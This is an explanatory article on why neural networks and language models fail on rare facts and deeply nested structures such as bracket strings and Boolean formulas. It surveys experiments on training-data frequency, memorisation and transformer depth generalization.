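# Why pattern-recognition systems fail on rare or deep structures even when they perform well on typical examples

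## Learned systems, typical examples and nested structure

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from hand-written rules. Spam filters, image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are examples. These systems can score almost perfectly on ordinary inputs and still fail on uncommon ones, or on inputs with parts nested several levels deep. Ordinary testing tends to miss these failures, and researchers disagree about their cause.

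Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a small neural network to decide whether a string of symbols is a legal arithmetic expression. The strings contain only plus signs, multiplication signs, brackets and a placeholder for a number, written `id`, so that `id+id×id` is legal and `id++id` is not. After training on strings of at most 12 symbols, the network classified flat expressions of 1,000 symbols without a mistake. It also accepted `(id)`, but its accuracy on `((id))`, which has only five symbols, was 0%. Wei attributes this failure to the training examples, a random sample of short strings that rarely contained nested brackets. When nested expressions of depth two to four made up roughly 30% of the examples, a network of the same design handled nesting up to depth seven.

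### Fitting an average

To build a learned system, a developer starts with a network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters (Wei's network had 165,953). The developer also chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though training normally uses smoother versions that also penalise a right answer given with little confidence. Training then adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples.

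The usual assumption behind this procedure is that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that later inputs will come from the same distribution, though Sutherland (2025) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this does not always hold. The training distribution describes which kinds of input occur in training and how often. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind appeared almost never or not at all in training.

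The procedure does not treat any kind of input separately. If the inputs fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂, … of the distribution and error rates E₁, E₂, …, the average error is p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …, so a group with a tiny share has little effect on the sum. If one string in a thousand has nested brackets, a network that gets all of those wrong and the rest right is 99.9% accurate. Wei's network is a more extreme case. It reached 100% on the training distribution and 0% on `((id))`, presumably because nested strings were too rare to noticeably affect the average.

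*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that frequent or easy cases can dominate the average loss in training, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes the usual outcome as good average performance with weaker results on minority groups. Both papers focus on the group with the worst results instead of the average. That helps only if developers can identify the group, and a developer who has not thought of double brackets will not measure them. A random test sample can also miss isolated failures. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) found one by checking every bracket string in order of length. GPT-5.2 was right on all strings up to ten characters and wrong on one string of eleven characters.

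A low average loss also doesn't show which rule the system has learned. Sutherland gives the example of a data set that records each person's height in both metres and inches. A rule that uses only the metres and a rule that uses only the inches can make identical predictions for everyone in the data set, so the average loss can't distinguish them. But the two rules make different predictions for a record where a clerk mistyped the inches.

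### Rare, long and deep

An input can be unlike the typical example in several ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Rarity depends on the training distribution, so it cannot be determined from the input alone. In "the see fell vacant", the word "see" means the seat of a bishop. The sentence has only four words and no nested clauses, and "see" is one of the most common words in English, but it rarely has this meaning.

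Length here means the number of symbols or operations, and nesting depth means the largest number of brackets, clauses or operations open at once inside one another. A sum of a thousand prices, common in ledgers and spreadsheets, is long but flat. A person can work through it with a running total, finishing each addition before starting the next, so the nesting depth stays the same however many prices the sum contains.

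The formula `not (A and not (B or not C))` is short but deep. It has only five operators, but they must be evaluated one at a time, from the inside out. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) measures length by the number of operators and depth by the number of levels in the formula's tree. `(A and B) or (C and D)` and `A and (B or (C and D))` both have three operators, but the first has two levels, because its two `and`s can be evaluated in parallel, and the second has three. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training, and depth generalization is correct performance on inputs more deeply nested than any in training. Wei's network showed a great deal of length generalization but no depth generalization.

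Deep structures also tend to be long and rare. A string with six brackets open at once needs at least twelve symbols, and such strings are uncommon in most collections of text. To show that depth itself causes failures, an experimenter must hold the other properties constant. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes one attempt. The researchers gave language models a list of one-line functions in which, for instance, `lamp` adds 2 to a number, `door` calls `lamp` and adds 3, and `bell` calls `door` and adds 1. They then asked for the value of `bell(4)`, which is 10. They padded shorter chains with comment lines so that every list had 26 lines. The models answered between 88% and 100% of questions correctly at one level, at most 52% at four levels and at most 15% at eight. Prompt length cannot explain that fall. Rarity still might, since nobody outside the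 developers knows how many eight-step chains were in the training data. The number of additions might also explain it, because it rises with depth.

### Counters and stacks

A counter is enough to check nested brackets of one kind by hand. It goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket, so it tracks the current depth. For `(()())`, its values are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

| Symbol read | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
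|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The string is correct because the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. Both conditions are necessary. In `())(()`, an example from *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), the counter ends at zero because there are three opening and three closing brackets, but it falls to −1 at the third symbol, which closes a bracket that was never opened. In `(()(`, an example from *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), the counter stays positive but ends at 2 because two brackets are never closed. The set of all strings that meet both conditions is the Dyck language with one kind of bracket, or Dyck-1.

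Dyck-2 has two kinds, say round and square, and each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket still open. One counter for each kind no longer suffices. In `([)]` the round counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square counter 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither goes negative and both end at zero, yet the string is wrong, because the round pair closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. (Strings that satisfy the separate counters make up a looser language, Shuffle-Dyck, which *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) treats alongside the strict one.)

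The checker needs a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack, and at each closing bracket it removes the top item and checks that the two match. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) compares `([)]` with the correct string `[()]`. On `[()]`, the checker adds `[` and then `(`, removes `(` when the round bracket closes and `[` when the square bracket closes, and ends with an empty stack. On `([)]`, the stack holds `(` with `[` on top when the checker reaches the round closing bracket, so the top item does not match and the checker rejects the string.

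The depth after each symbol is the height of the stack, and the string's nesting depth is the largest of these values. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives the depths for `([{}])` as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Deep nesting takes more memory in Dyck-2 than in Dyck-1. With six brackets open, a Dyck-1 counter holds the number 6, but a Dyck-2 stack holds six items, each round or square, and can be in any of 2⁶ = 64 states. Each further level doubles the number of states. People recognise only about four items at once without counting, so they would have to count six open brackets.

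Researchers use these languages because they know the right answer for every string and can choose its depth. They also use them because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that one can obtain any context-free language from a Dyck language by adding a condition that a fixed, finite memory can check and then relabelling the symbols. A context-free language is one whose sentences come from rules that rewrite a symbol regardless of its neighbours, such as "an expression may be an expression in brackets", and much of the syntax of programming languages has this form. Wei's arithmetic expressions are among the easier cases because they have only one kind of bracket. A counter and a check on neighbouring symbols can decide every case, and the counter only has to reach 2 for `((id))`.

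### Inside a transformer

Wei's network was a transformer, the design behind current language models. Its input is text that a fixed procedure has cut into units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a run of punctuation. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven language models in which a run of one, two, three or four closing brackets is a single token. To close four brackets, a model must therefore choose the four-bracket token in one step, which the GPT-2 models in the study never did.

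The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention combines information from different positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. For each position, attention computes a query q from that position's vector, and a key k and a value v from the vector of every position it can use. In most language models, these are the position itself and the ones before it. Each of them gets a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key, and the weights add up to 1. The result is the weighted sum of the values.

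Attention can replace the bracket counter. Suppose every opening bracket has the value +1 and every closing bracket −1, and each position spreads its attention evenly over everything up to that point. For `(()())` the averages are 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/5 and 0, which are the counter's values divided by the number of symbols so far. Division does not change the sign, so a negative average still means that a bracket closed too early. Yang and colleagues use this idea to build a complete two-layer checker for Dyck-1. The first layer computes the averages and flags any negative one, and the second carries the flags to the final position. A test at that position then checks whether there are no flags and the last average is zero.

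A language model produces text through repeated passes, each of which runs the input through all the layers. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) explains that each pass scores every token in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends that token to the history before the next pass. The number of layers is the same for a shallow question and a deep one. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. For example, a model asked for `bell(4)` might write that `lamp(4)` is 6 and `door(4)` is 9, and later passes can read those results instead of computing them again. Boman adds that the written steps may be wrong and that later passes may ignore them.

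### Three candidate causes

Explanations for failures on rare or deep inputs fall under three heads.

- Too few examples: training contained so little of the relevant kind of input that its average loss put almost no pressure on the system to get it right.
- Too little computation: the task needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out in a single pass.
- A shortcut in place of the rule: training settled on a rule that gives right answers on common inputs without following the structure that defines the task.

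Theorists classify these causes differently, separating expressivity (what a network could compute with the best possible parameters) from learnability (whether training on a realistic amount of data finds those parameters). Too little computation is a failure of expressivity, while the other causes concern learning. There is a wide gap between what networks could compute and what they learn to compute. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass with the behaviour of trained networks, and found that predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Predictions of ease often rest on parameters that a theorist chose by hand, as in the bracket checker above, and training is not guaranteed to find them.

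Too little computation probably did not cause the failure in Wei's experiment, since the same two layers handled depth seven after training on more nested examples. The scarcity of such examples clearly contributed. But the retrained network got worse at long flat strings, with accuracy of about 74.5% at 100 symbols, where the original had made no errors. A network that had learned to count brackets should have handled both deep strings and long flat ones. A simple shortcut would also produce the original failure. A rule that records only whether any bracket is open, and not how many, gives the same results as counting on every string of depth one but rejects `((id))` at its last symbol. Wei did not test whether the network used that particular rule.

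## How rarity in the training data produces errors

Wei's random sample of training strings contained few nested brackets, and a random sample can also miss a pattern entirely. If a pattern makes up a fraction p of the training distribution, one random example lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent examples all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A one-in-a-million pattern appears once on average in a training set of one million examples, but about 37% of such sets don't contain it, and about another 37% contain it exactly once.

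Collecting more data makes any single rare pattern less likely to be missing from the training set. If a pattern occurs on average once in a million examples, the chance of missing it falls to about 5% with three million examples. But there are many rare patterns. Out of a thousand patterns this rare, about 370 will be missing from a set of a million examples.

Alan Turing found that the probability that the next item is new to a sample is roughly the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. For example, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in a collection of text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about a fifth of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind will concern people whose birthday the collection lacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this estimate to derive a lower bound on how often language models make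 false statements about arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from patterns in the data.

### Why deep inputs are usually rare

Suppose every input has at least one level of nesting and each extra level is ten times less common. Then 1 in 10 inputs has two or more levels, 1 in 100 has three or more, and 1 in 100,000 has six or more. A system that gets every input with six or more levels wrong and everything else right is 99.999% accurate. A random test of 10,000 items has only about a 10% chance of containing such an input, so the system would usually score 100%. Developers would need to test about 300,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one.

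The training set also has few deep strings. A million examples would include about nine of depth six and one deeper, so most of the 64 possible stacks of six round and square brackets would probably never occur in training. A system that stored the right answer for each training string would fail on nearly all others, but one that had learned from shallower strings to use a stack would not need to have seen the deep ones. How much harm rarity does therefore depends on whether common examples are enough to work out the answers to rare ones.

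### Memorising single examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models each class of inputs as a mixture of smaller groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Feldman assumes that for many of these groups, a learner cannot predict the label well until it has seen an example from that group.

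A data set of n examples from such a distribution will contain some groups exactly once. Some of these groups are so rare that they will almost never come up again, so learning their labels gains nothing. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, and learning the label of the one example improves accuracy on the whole group. With only one example of a group, the learner cannot tell which kind it is. If it ignores all lone examples, it loses accuracy on every group with a frequency near 1/n, and in a long-tailed distribution these groups together make up a substantial share of the inputs. To come close to the lowest possible error, the learner has to memorise the labels of both kinds.

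Feldman defines memorisation by comparing systems trained with and without an example. The measure is the probability that a system trained on the full data set gives the example its recorded label, minus the same probability for a system trained without it. The label counts as memorised if the difference is large, say above 0.5.

One calculation in the paper uses 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common group proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their groups. Each of these lone examples that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on lone examples gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%.

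Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any one example, which stops a system from memorising individual labels. On a standard set of house-number photographs, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without privacy protection. On handwritten digits the figures were 98% and 99.2%. These results fit Feldman's argument, but privacy methods also add noise to training, so the loss of memorisation may not explain the whole gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far theoretical results like Feldman's extend to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a system handle new combinations of the features they contain.

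### Facts that few documents mention

No rule will produce a fact such as a birthplace, so a language model must learn it from training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how recall depends on the number of relevant documents. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

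Questions about obscure things do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many documents, which is good evidence that the documents had caused the higher accuracy. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

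Current models store rare facts much better than that forecast might suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and measured separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and asked for the missing piece. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the passage, and the model had to be right more often than wrong on each one.

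GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results without a chain of thought, using visits to a Wikipedia page as a proxy for how common its facts are.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

A chain of thought raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Frequency therefore still matters for these models, but mainly because it affects whether they can retrieve a fact. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so models may still lack many more obscure facts.

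Models often fill gaps in their knowledge by making things up. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies showing that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. The benchmark's questions are about concepts that do not exist, and models respond to them much as they do to questions about rare real concepts.

### Common and rare versions of one task

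Unlike recalling a birthday, reversing a list of words takes the same steps for any list, so the frequency of the words should not matter to a model that has learned those steps. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether it matters for five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. "Autoregression" here means predicting the next word, the main task on which developers train language models.

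The study used eleven tasks, including reversing lists, sorting, counting and decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known online as rot-13, `stay` becomes `fgnl`. The researchers varied how probable the correct answer was as English text, how probable the input was, and how often a variant of the task appears in web text. The likely answers were sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made unlikely answers by replacing some of the words in these sentences and shuffling the order, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

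| Task given to GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Task variant | 42% | 23% |

The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where models did much worse on less common names. The frequency of the task variant often mattered a great deal. With shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text. It decoded under 3% for every other shift, even though a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had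 learned a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of answer probability with Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable answer given the input amounts to choosing the answer that maximises

P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text in general. In an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no influence. A trained network's estimates are less precise. Suppose a coded word stands for "chanted", but the network's first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", which differs by one letter. If the sentence is about names that someone "changed for security reasons", and "changed" is a thousand times more likely in that context, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 100 and the network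 chooses the wrong word. GPT-4 made this substitution in one of the tests. The first factor is noisier for rare tasks because the network was trained on fewer examples of them, so the answer may depend almost entirely on what is common in text. Given one message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Training models to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before answering. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. The gap between common and rare task variants had largely disappeared on the original tests, possibly because those tests were too easy for o1. It returned when they made sorting harder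 by using only words that begin with "i", with o1 doing better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word, which is common (100%), and from the second, which is rare (99.9%). However, it wrote far more text before answering in the rare case.

These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests shift ciphers again, using instructions written by an automatic method. The instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, possibly because they spelled out what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. If so, the models struggled with rare shifts partly because they had trouble finding the procedure, which they could follow once it was in the prompt. The gains were uneven, however. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved and GPT-4o got worse.

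### Errors that frequency does not explain

If rarity alone explained these errors, rare words should also make grammar harder for a model. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this with pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the same sentence with "these" in place of "this". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The dataset has 67,000 pairs with common words and 67,000 with very rare ones, testing the same grammatical contrasts. The typical noun, verb or adjective in the rare set occurs about seven times per hundred million words of English, roughly 160 times less often than the typical one in the common set.

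The rare words made sentences much less probable to the models but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The losses were largest where the answer depends on a fact about a particular word. To reject "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", for example, a model must have learned that "loll" does not take an object. Accuracy was stable, and sometimes rose slightly, where a general rule about visible word forms gives the answer, as with "this" and "these".

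Larger models also seem less dependent on frequency in some respects. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares models of different sizes trained on the same data. Frequent words account for roughly 48% of the total loss in a model with 160 million parameters and almost 70% in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion, so the share from rare words shrinks. In multiplication, Sato found that the correlation between frequency in web text and accuracy fell from 0.27 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.04 in the largest, though the largest model also made few errors, which left little for frequency to explain. Size has helped less with factual recall. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which larger models still did significantly worse on rare knowledge. This is consistent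 with the recall gap in Gemini-3-Pro, although that model's storage gap is small.

Evidence is mixed on whether more common wording improves models' answers. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better at tasks such as mathematics and translation when the prompt uses more frequent phrasing. Its theorems show only that, under certain assumptions, such phrasing is more predictable to models, and the paper presents the link between predictability and better answers as a hypothesis. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests.

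The direction of a question affected how often models recalled a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. For example, if the text says where the band Oasis first performed, a reverse question asks which band first performed there. Both questions concern the same fact and have the same number of relevant documents, so the number of documents cannot explain the difference. Text in the reverse order may be rarer, but the models did no worse on reverse questions when they could pick the answer from a list.

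Even with common words, the models in White and Arase's study preferred the ungrammatical sentence in 21–24% of pairs. Rare words added far fewer errors than that. Some of the sentence patterns may also be uncommon, but the study did not vary how common they were. Networks can also fail when training includes plenty of relevant examples, and collecting more will not necessarily correct those errors.

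## What happens when inputs are nested more deeply than in training

Deep expressions are usually also long, so researchers who study depth generate their own expressions and choose the depth and length of each. In many of these experiments, they train a small network from scratch, which also lets them choose the depth of the training examples.

### Boolean formulas of known depth and length

He trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to decide whether Boolean formulas are true or false. The formulas use postfix notation, in which an operator comes after the values it applies to, which makes brackets unnecessary. Here 1 stands for true, 0 for false, `+` for "or", `*` for "and" and `-` for "not". To evaluate a formula by hand, find an operator whose inputs are plain values, replace it and its inputs with the result, and repeat. These are the steps for `110*-0*1*+`:

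| Step | Operation | Formula afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 gives 0 | `10-0*1*+` |
| 2 | not 0 gives 1 | `110*1*+` |
| 3 | 1 and 0 gives 0 | `101*+` |
| 4 | 0 and 1 gives 0 | `10+` |
| 5 | 1 or 0 gives 1 | `1` |

This formula has five operators and five levels, because each operation needs the result of the one before. `11+10*-0*1*+` has six operators but still five levels, since a solver can work out `11+` and `10*` at the same time.

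The training formulas had at most five operators, and therefore at most five levels. He then tested the network on formulas with up to 14 operators and seven levels. The table gives its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 67 | 74 | 70 | – |
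| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 53 |

He summarises the table with correlations, where −1 means that accuracy falls in a perfectly straight line and 0 means no straight-line trend. The correlation between depth and accuracy averaged −0.92 among formulas of the same length, while the correlation between length and accuracy averaged only −0.21 among formulas of the same depth. He concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length.

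The correlations overstate the contrast. The length correlations start at six operators, which leaves out the first drop beyond the training range. With five operators included, they are about −0.60 at depth 4 and −0.50 at depth 5. The depth correlations use only three or four values each, and a correlation can be high even when the trend is shallow, because it measures how regular the trend is. At depth 5, two extra operators cut accuracy from 98% to 57%, so the network also generalized poorly to longer inputs. Beyond about seven operators, however, further length made little difference, while greater depth still reduced accuracy. With ten operators, accuracy was 80% at depth 4 and 51% at depth 7.

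### Does each layer resolve one level?

He attributes the failure to the fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only results from earlier layers, so if each layer can resolve one level of nesting, a formula needs at least as many layers as levels.

To test this, He took the vector for a formula's last symbol after each of six layers and applied the network's final answering step to it, to see what the network would answer if it stopped there. For `101*+`, which has two levels, the reading for the right answer was already 0.89 after layer 3. For `110*-0*1*+`, which has five, it was still 0.33 after layer 4 and rose to 0.85 after layer 5. Replacing the initial `1` with `11+`, which adds an operator but no level, barely changed the readings. Deeper formulas seemed to need more layers.

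However, the formulas with three, four and five levels all settled at layer 5. If the network evaluated one level per layer, the one with three levels should have settled at layer 3. All of the formulas also have the form "1 or something", which is true whatever the nested part contains, so the network could have answered correctly without evaluating that part.

He also compared networks with four and eight layers, and their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other at every depth up to ten. If the number of layers were the limit, the eight-layer networks should have coped with formulas of six to eight levels. He suggests that the larger networks memorised more elaborate surface patterns, which would mean they had not learned a procedure that extra layers could extend.

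*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* reports a larger test of the same question, using 120 small networks with 2 to 12 layers, all trained from scratch. Each input was a string of 48 bracket pairs of eight kinds, and at every closing bracket the network had to name the kind of bracket being closed. Every string was 194 tokens long, regardless of how deeply the brackets were nested.

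| Greatest depth in training | Greatest depth at which a network got at least half the strings entirely right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

These figures leave out six runs of one two-layer design that did not reliably learn the depths it was trained on. In the other runs, the depth a network could handle increased with the training depth and had no systematic relation to the number of layers. Even two-layer networks trained to depth eight handled nine or more levels.

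This is strong evidence against the idea that networks handle one level of nesting per layer when matching brackets, but evaluating formulas may be different. To find a bracket's partner, a network can compute the depth at every position at once and then look for the most recent opening bracket at the right depth, without working through the levels in order. Evaluating `110*-0*1*+` symbol by symbol requires each result before the next can be computed, so the number of layers could still limit networks that have learned to evaluate formulas this way.

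### Networks that can take more steps

If the number of layers were the only obstacle, networks that can take more steps on longer inputs should handle deeper nesting. Recurrent networks, for example, read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory after each word.

In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial language. A sentence of depth three in this language has three nouns followed by three verbs. The first noun agrees in number (singular or plural) with the last verb, the second with the middle verb, and the third with the first. Filler words resembling adjectives make the sentence longer but not deeper. Before each verb, the network had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

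All six network types handled longer gaps between noun and verb than those in training, most reliably in sentences with a single noun and verb. One network trained on gaps of up to 16 filler words handled gaps of 32. None reliably handled more deeply nested sentences than those in training. Two of the types had a built-in stack, the kind of memory that nested structures require. One of these was perfect on almost every combination of depth and gap within the training range but still failed at greater depths.

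Several types of network did well on the innermost verbs and sometimes on the outermost one, but poorly on the verbs in between. This suggests that the networks tracked the most recent nouns and the first one without learning a rule that works for any number of nouns. In one network, a single memory unit encoded the grammatical number of all three nouns in sentences of depth three.

Wei found a similar failure in a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their values from their neighbours using one learned rule. The automaton runs until the values stop changing, so longer inputs get more steps. Trained on the same kind of examples as the transformer, it also scored perfectly on long flat expressions and failed on purely nested ones from depth two onwards. With more nested examples in training, it handled purely nested expressions up to depth ten. The automaton could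 already take as many steps as it needed, so its failure on this task came from a lack of deeper training examples.

A network trained on a range of depths can handle deeper inputs better if it runs for more steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. After training on Boolean formulas with one to eight levels, it stayed above 90% accuracy at 14 levels, and its accuracy rose with the number of repetitions.

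### Solutions that training does not find

Some networks fail on deep inputs even though their design allows a perfect solution. In *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, Richard (2024) studied bracket completion, in which a model receives the beginning of a string and must supply the missing closing brackets. He derived a formula for the parameters of a simple transformer that represents each token by a single number. The resulting model perfectly fits a training set of one sequence, and Richard proved that it correctly completes any other beginning, however deep.

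Richard then trained transformers on the task in the usual way. They needed many examples and much longer vectors to become accurate on strings nearly as deep as those in training. They failed on much deeper strings. The hand-built model proves that a transformer can express a solution to this task, so the difficulty must be in learning one. It does not show whether the same is true of harder tasks, such as evaluating formulas.

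*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports a similar gap in propositional logic, where formulas combine statements with operators such as "and" and "not". Its networks were trained from scratch on formulas of limited depth. Large networks with large training sets showed mild signs of generalizing to deeper formulas, but they did not find compact solutions that would have worked perfectly.

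In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) conjecture that training is also to blame for a transformer's errors on deeply nested brackets. They trained a small two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then tested it on unusually long inputs, either rows of completed pairs, which stay at the same depth, or brackets nested inside one another. The correct next-symbol probabilities were the same in every case, but the model's error stayed low on the flat inputs and grew with depth on the nested ones. Putting other material before the nested part, even ungrammatical material, made little difference.

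Part of their theory helps explain how a model with this weakness can have a low average loss. Suppose an expression is `x` with probability p and otherwise consists of two smaller expressions joined by "and" inside a pair of brackets. An expression then directly contains 2(1 − p) smaller ones on average, and a whole string contains 1/(2p − 1) expressions in total, provided p is above one half. If the model predicts an expression equally well wherever it occurs, its avoidable loss on a string is

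C / (2p − 1),

where C is the avoidable loss on one expression. With p = 0.75 this comes to 2C, and with p = 0.55 it comes to 10C. But the bracket model was not equally good everywhere. Its predictions got worse in deep contexts, which are so rare in the language that they add little to the average.

Training on several depths helps much more with depths in between than with greater ones. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained networks of about a million parameters to list the opening brackets leading to the most deeply nested pair in a string with four kinds of bracket. For `([]{()})`, the answer is `({(`. They first trained networks only on strings with 32 pairs and a depth of 16. These networks were 99.8% accurate on new strings of that length and depth, but 34.9% accurate on other lengths at the same depth.

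Accuracy was 0.0% on other depths at the same length, even on strings shallower than the training examples. Every training answer had 16 brackets, so the networks may have learned to write 16 brackets for any input. Valle and Reid next trained on many depths and held some back for testing. Accuracy on the held-back depths was 98.5% when they were the even-numbered depths, but 50.9% when they were the deepest.

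### Solving one level at a time

He's remedy runs the networks repeatedly, and each round removes one level from the formula. A network called the locator marks the end of every operation whose inputs are all plain values. A program cuts the formula at these marks, and a second network, the replacer, solves the marked operation in each piece and copies everything else. The program then joins the pieces and starts the next round. For `11+10*-0*1*+`, the first round solves `11+` and `10*` together and produces `10-0*1*+`, and four more rounds complete the evaluation.

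He made the copying easier by reversing each piece before the replacer read it, which put the operation to be solved at the front. He also gave the replacer no information about symbol positions, because earlier research had found that omitting it helps networks copy text of varying length.

The method did better than a single pass on all three of the tasks that He tried, which were Boolean formulas, truth tables and arithmetic on three-digit numbers. The training formulas in each task had up to five levels. On Boolean formulas with 12 levels, the method scored 66.7%, compared with 51.8% for a single pass. The improvement is limited, since a system that solved a third of the formulas and guessed the rest would also score about 67%. In arithmetic, the accuracy of a single pass was already close to zero at eight levels.

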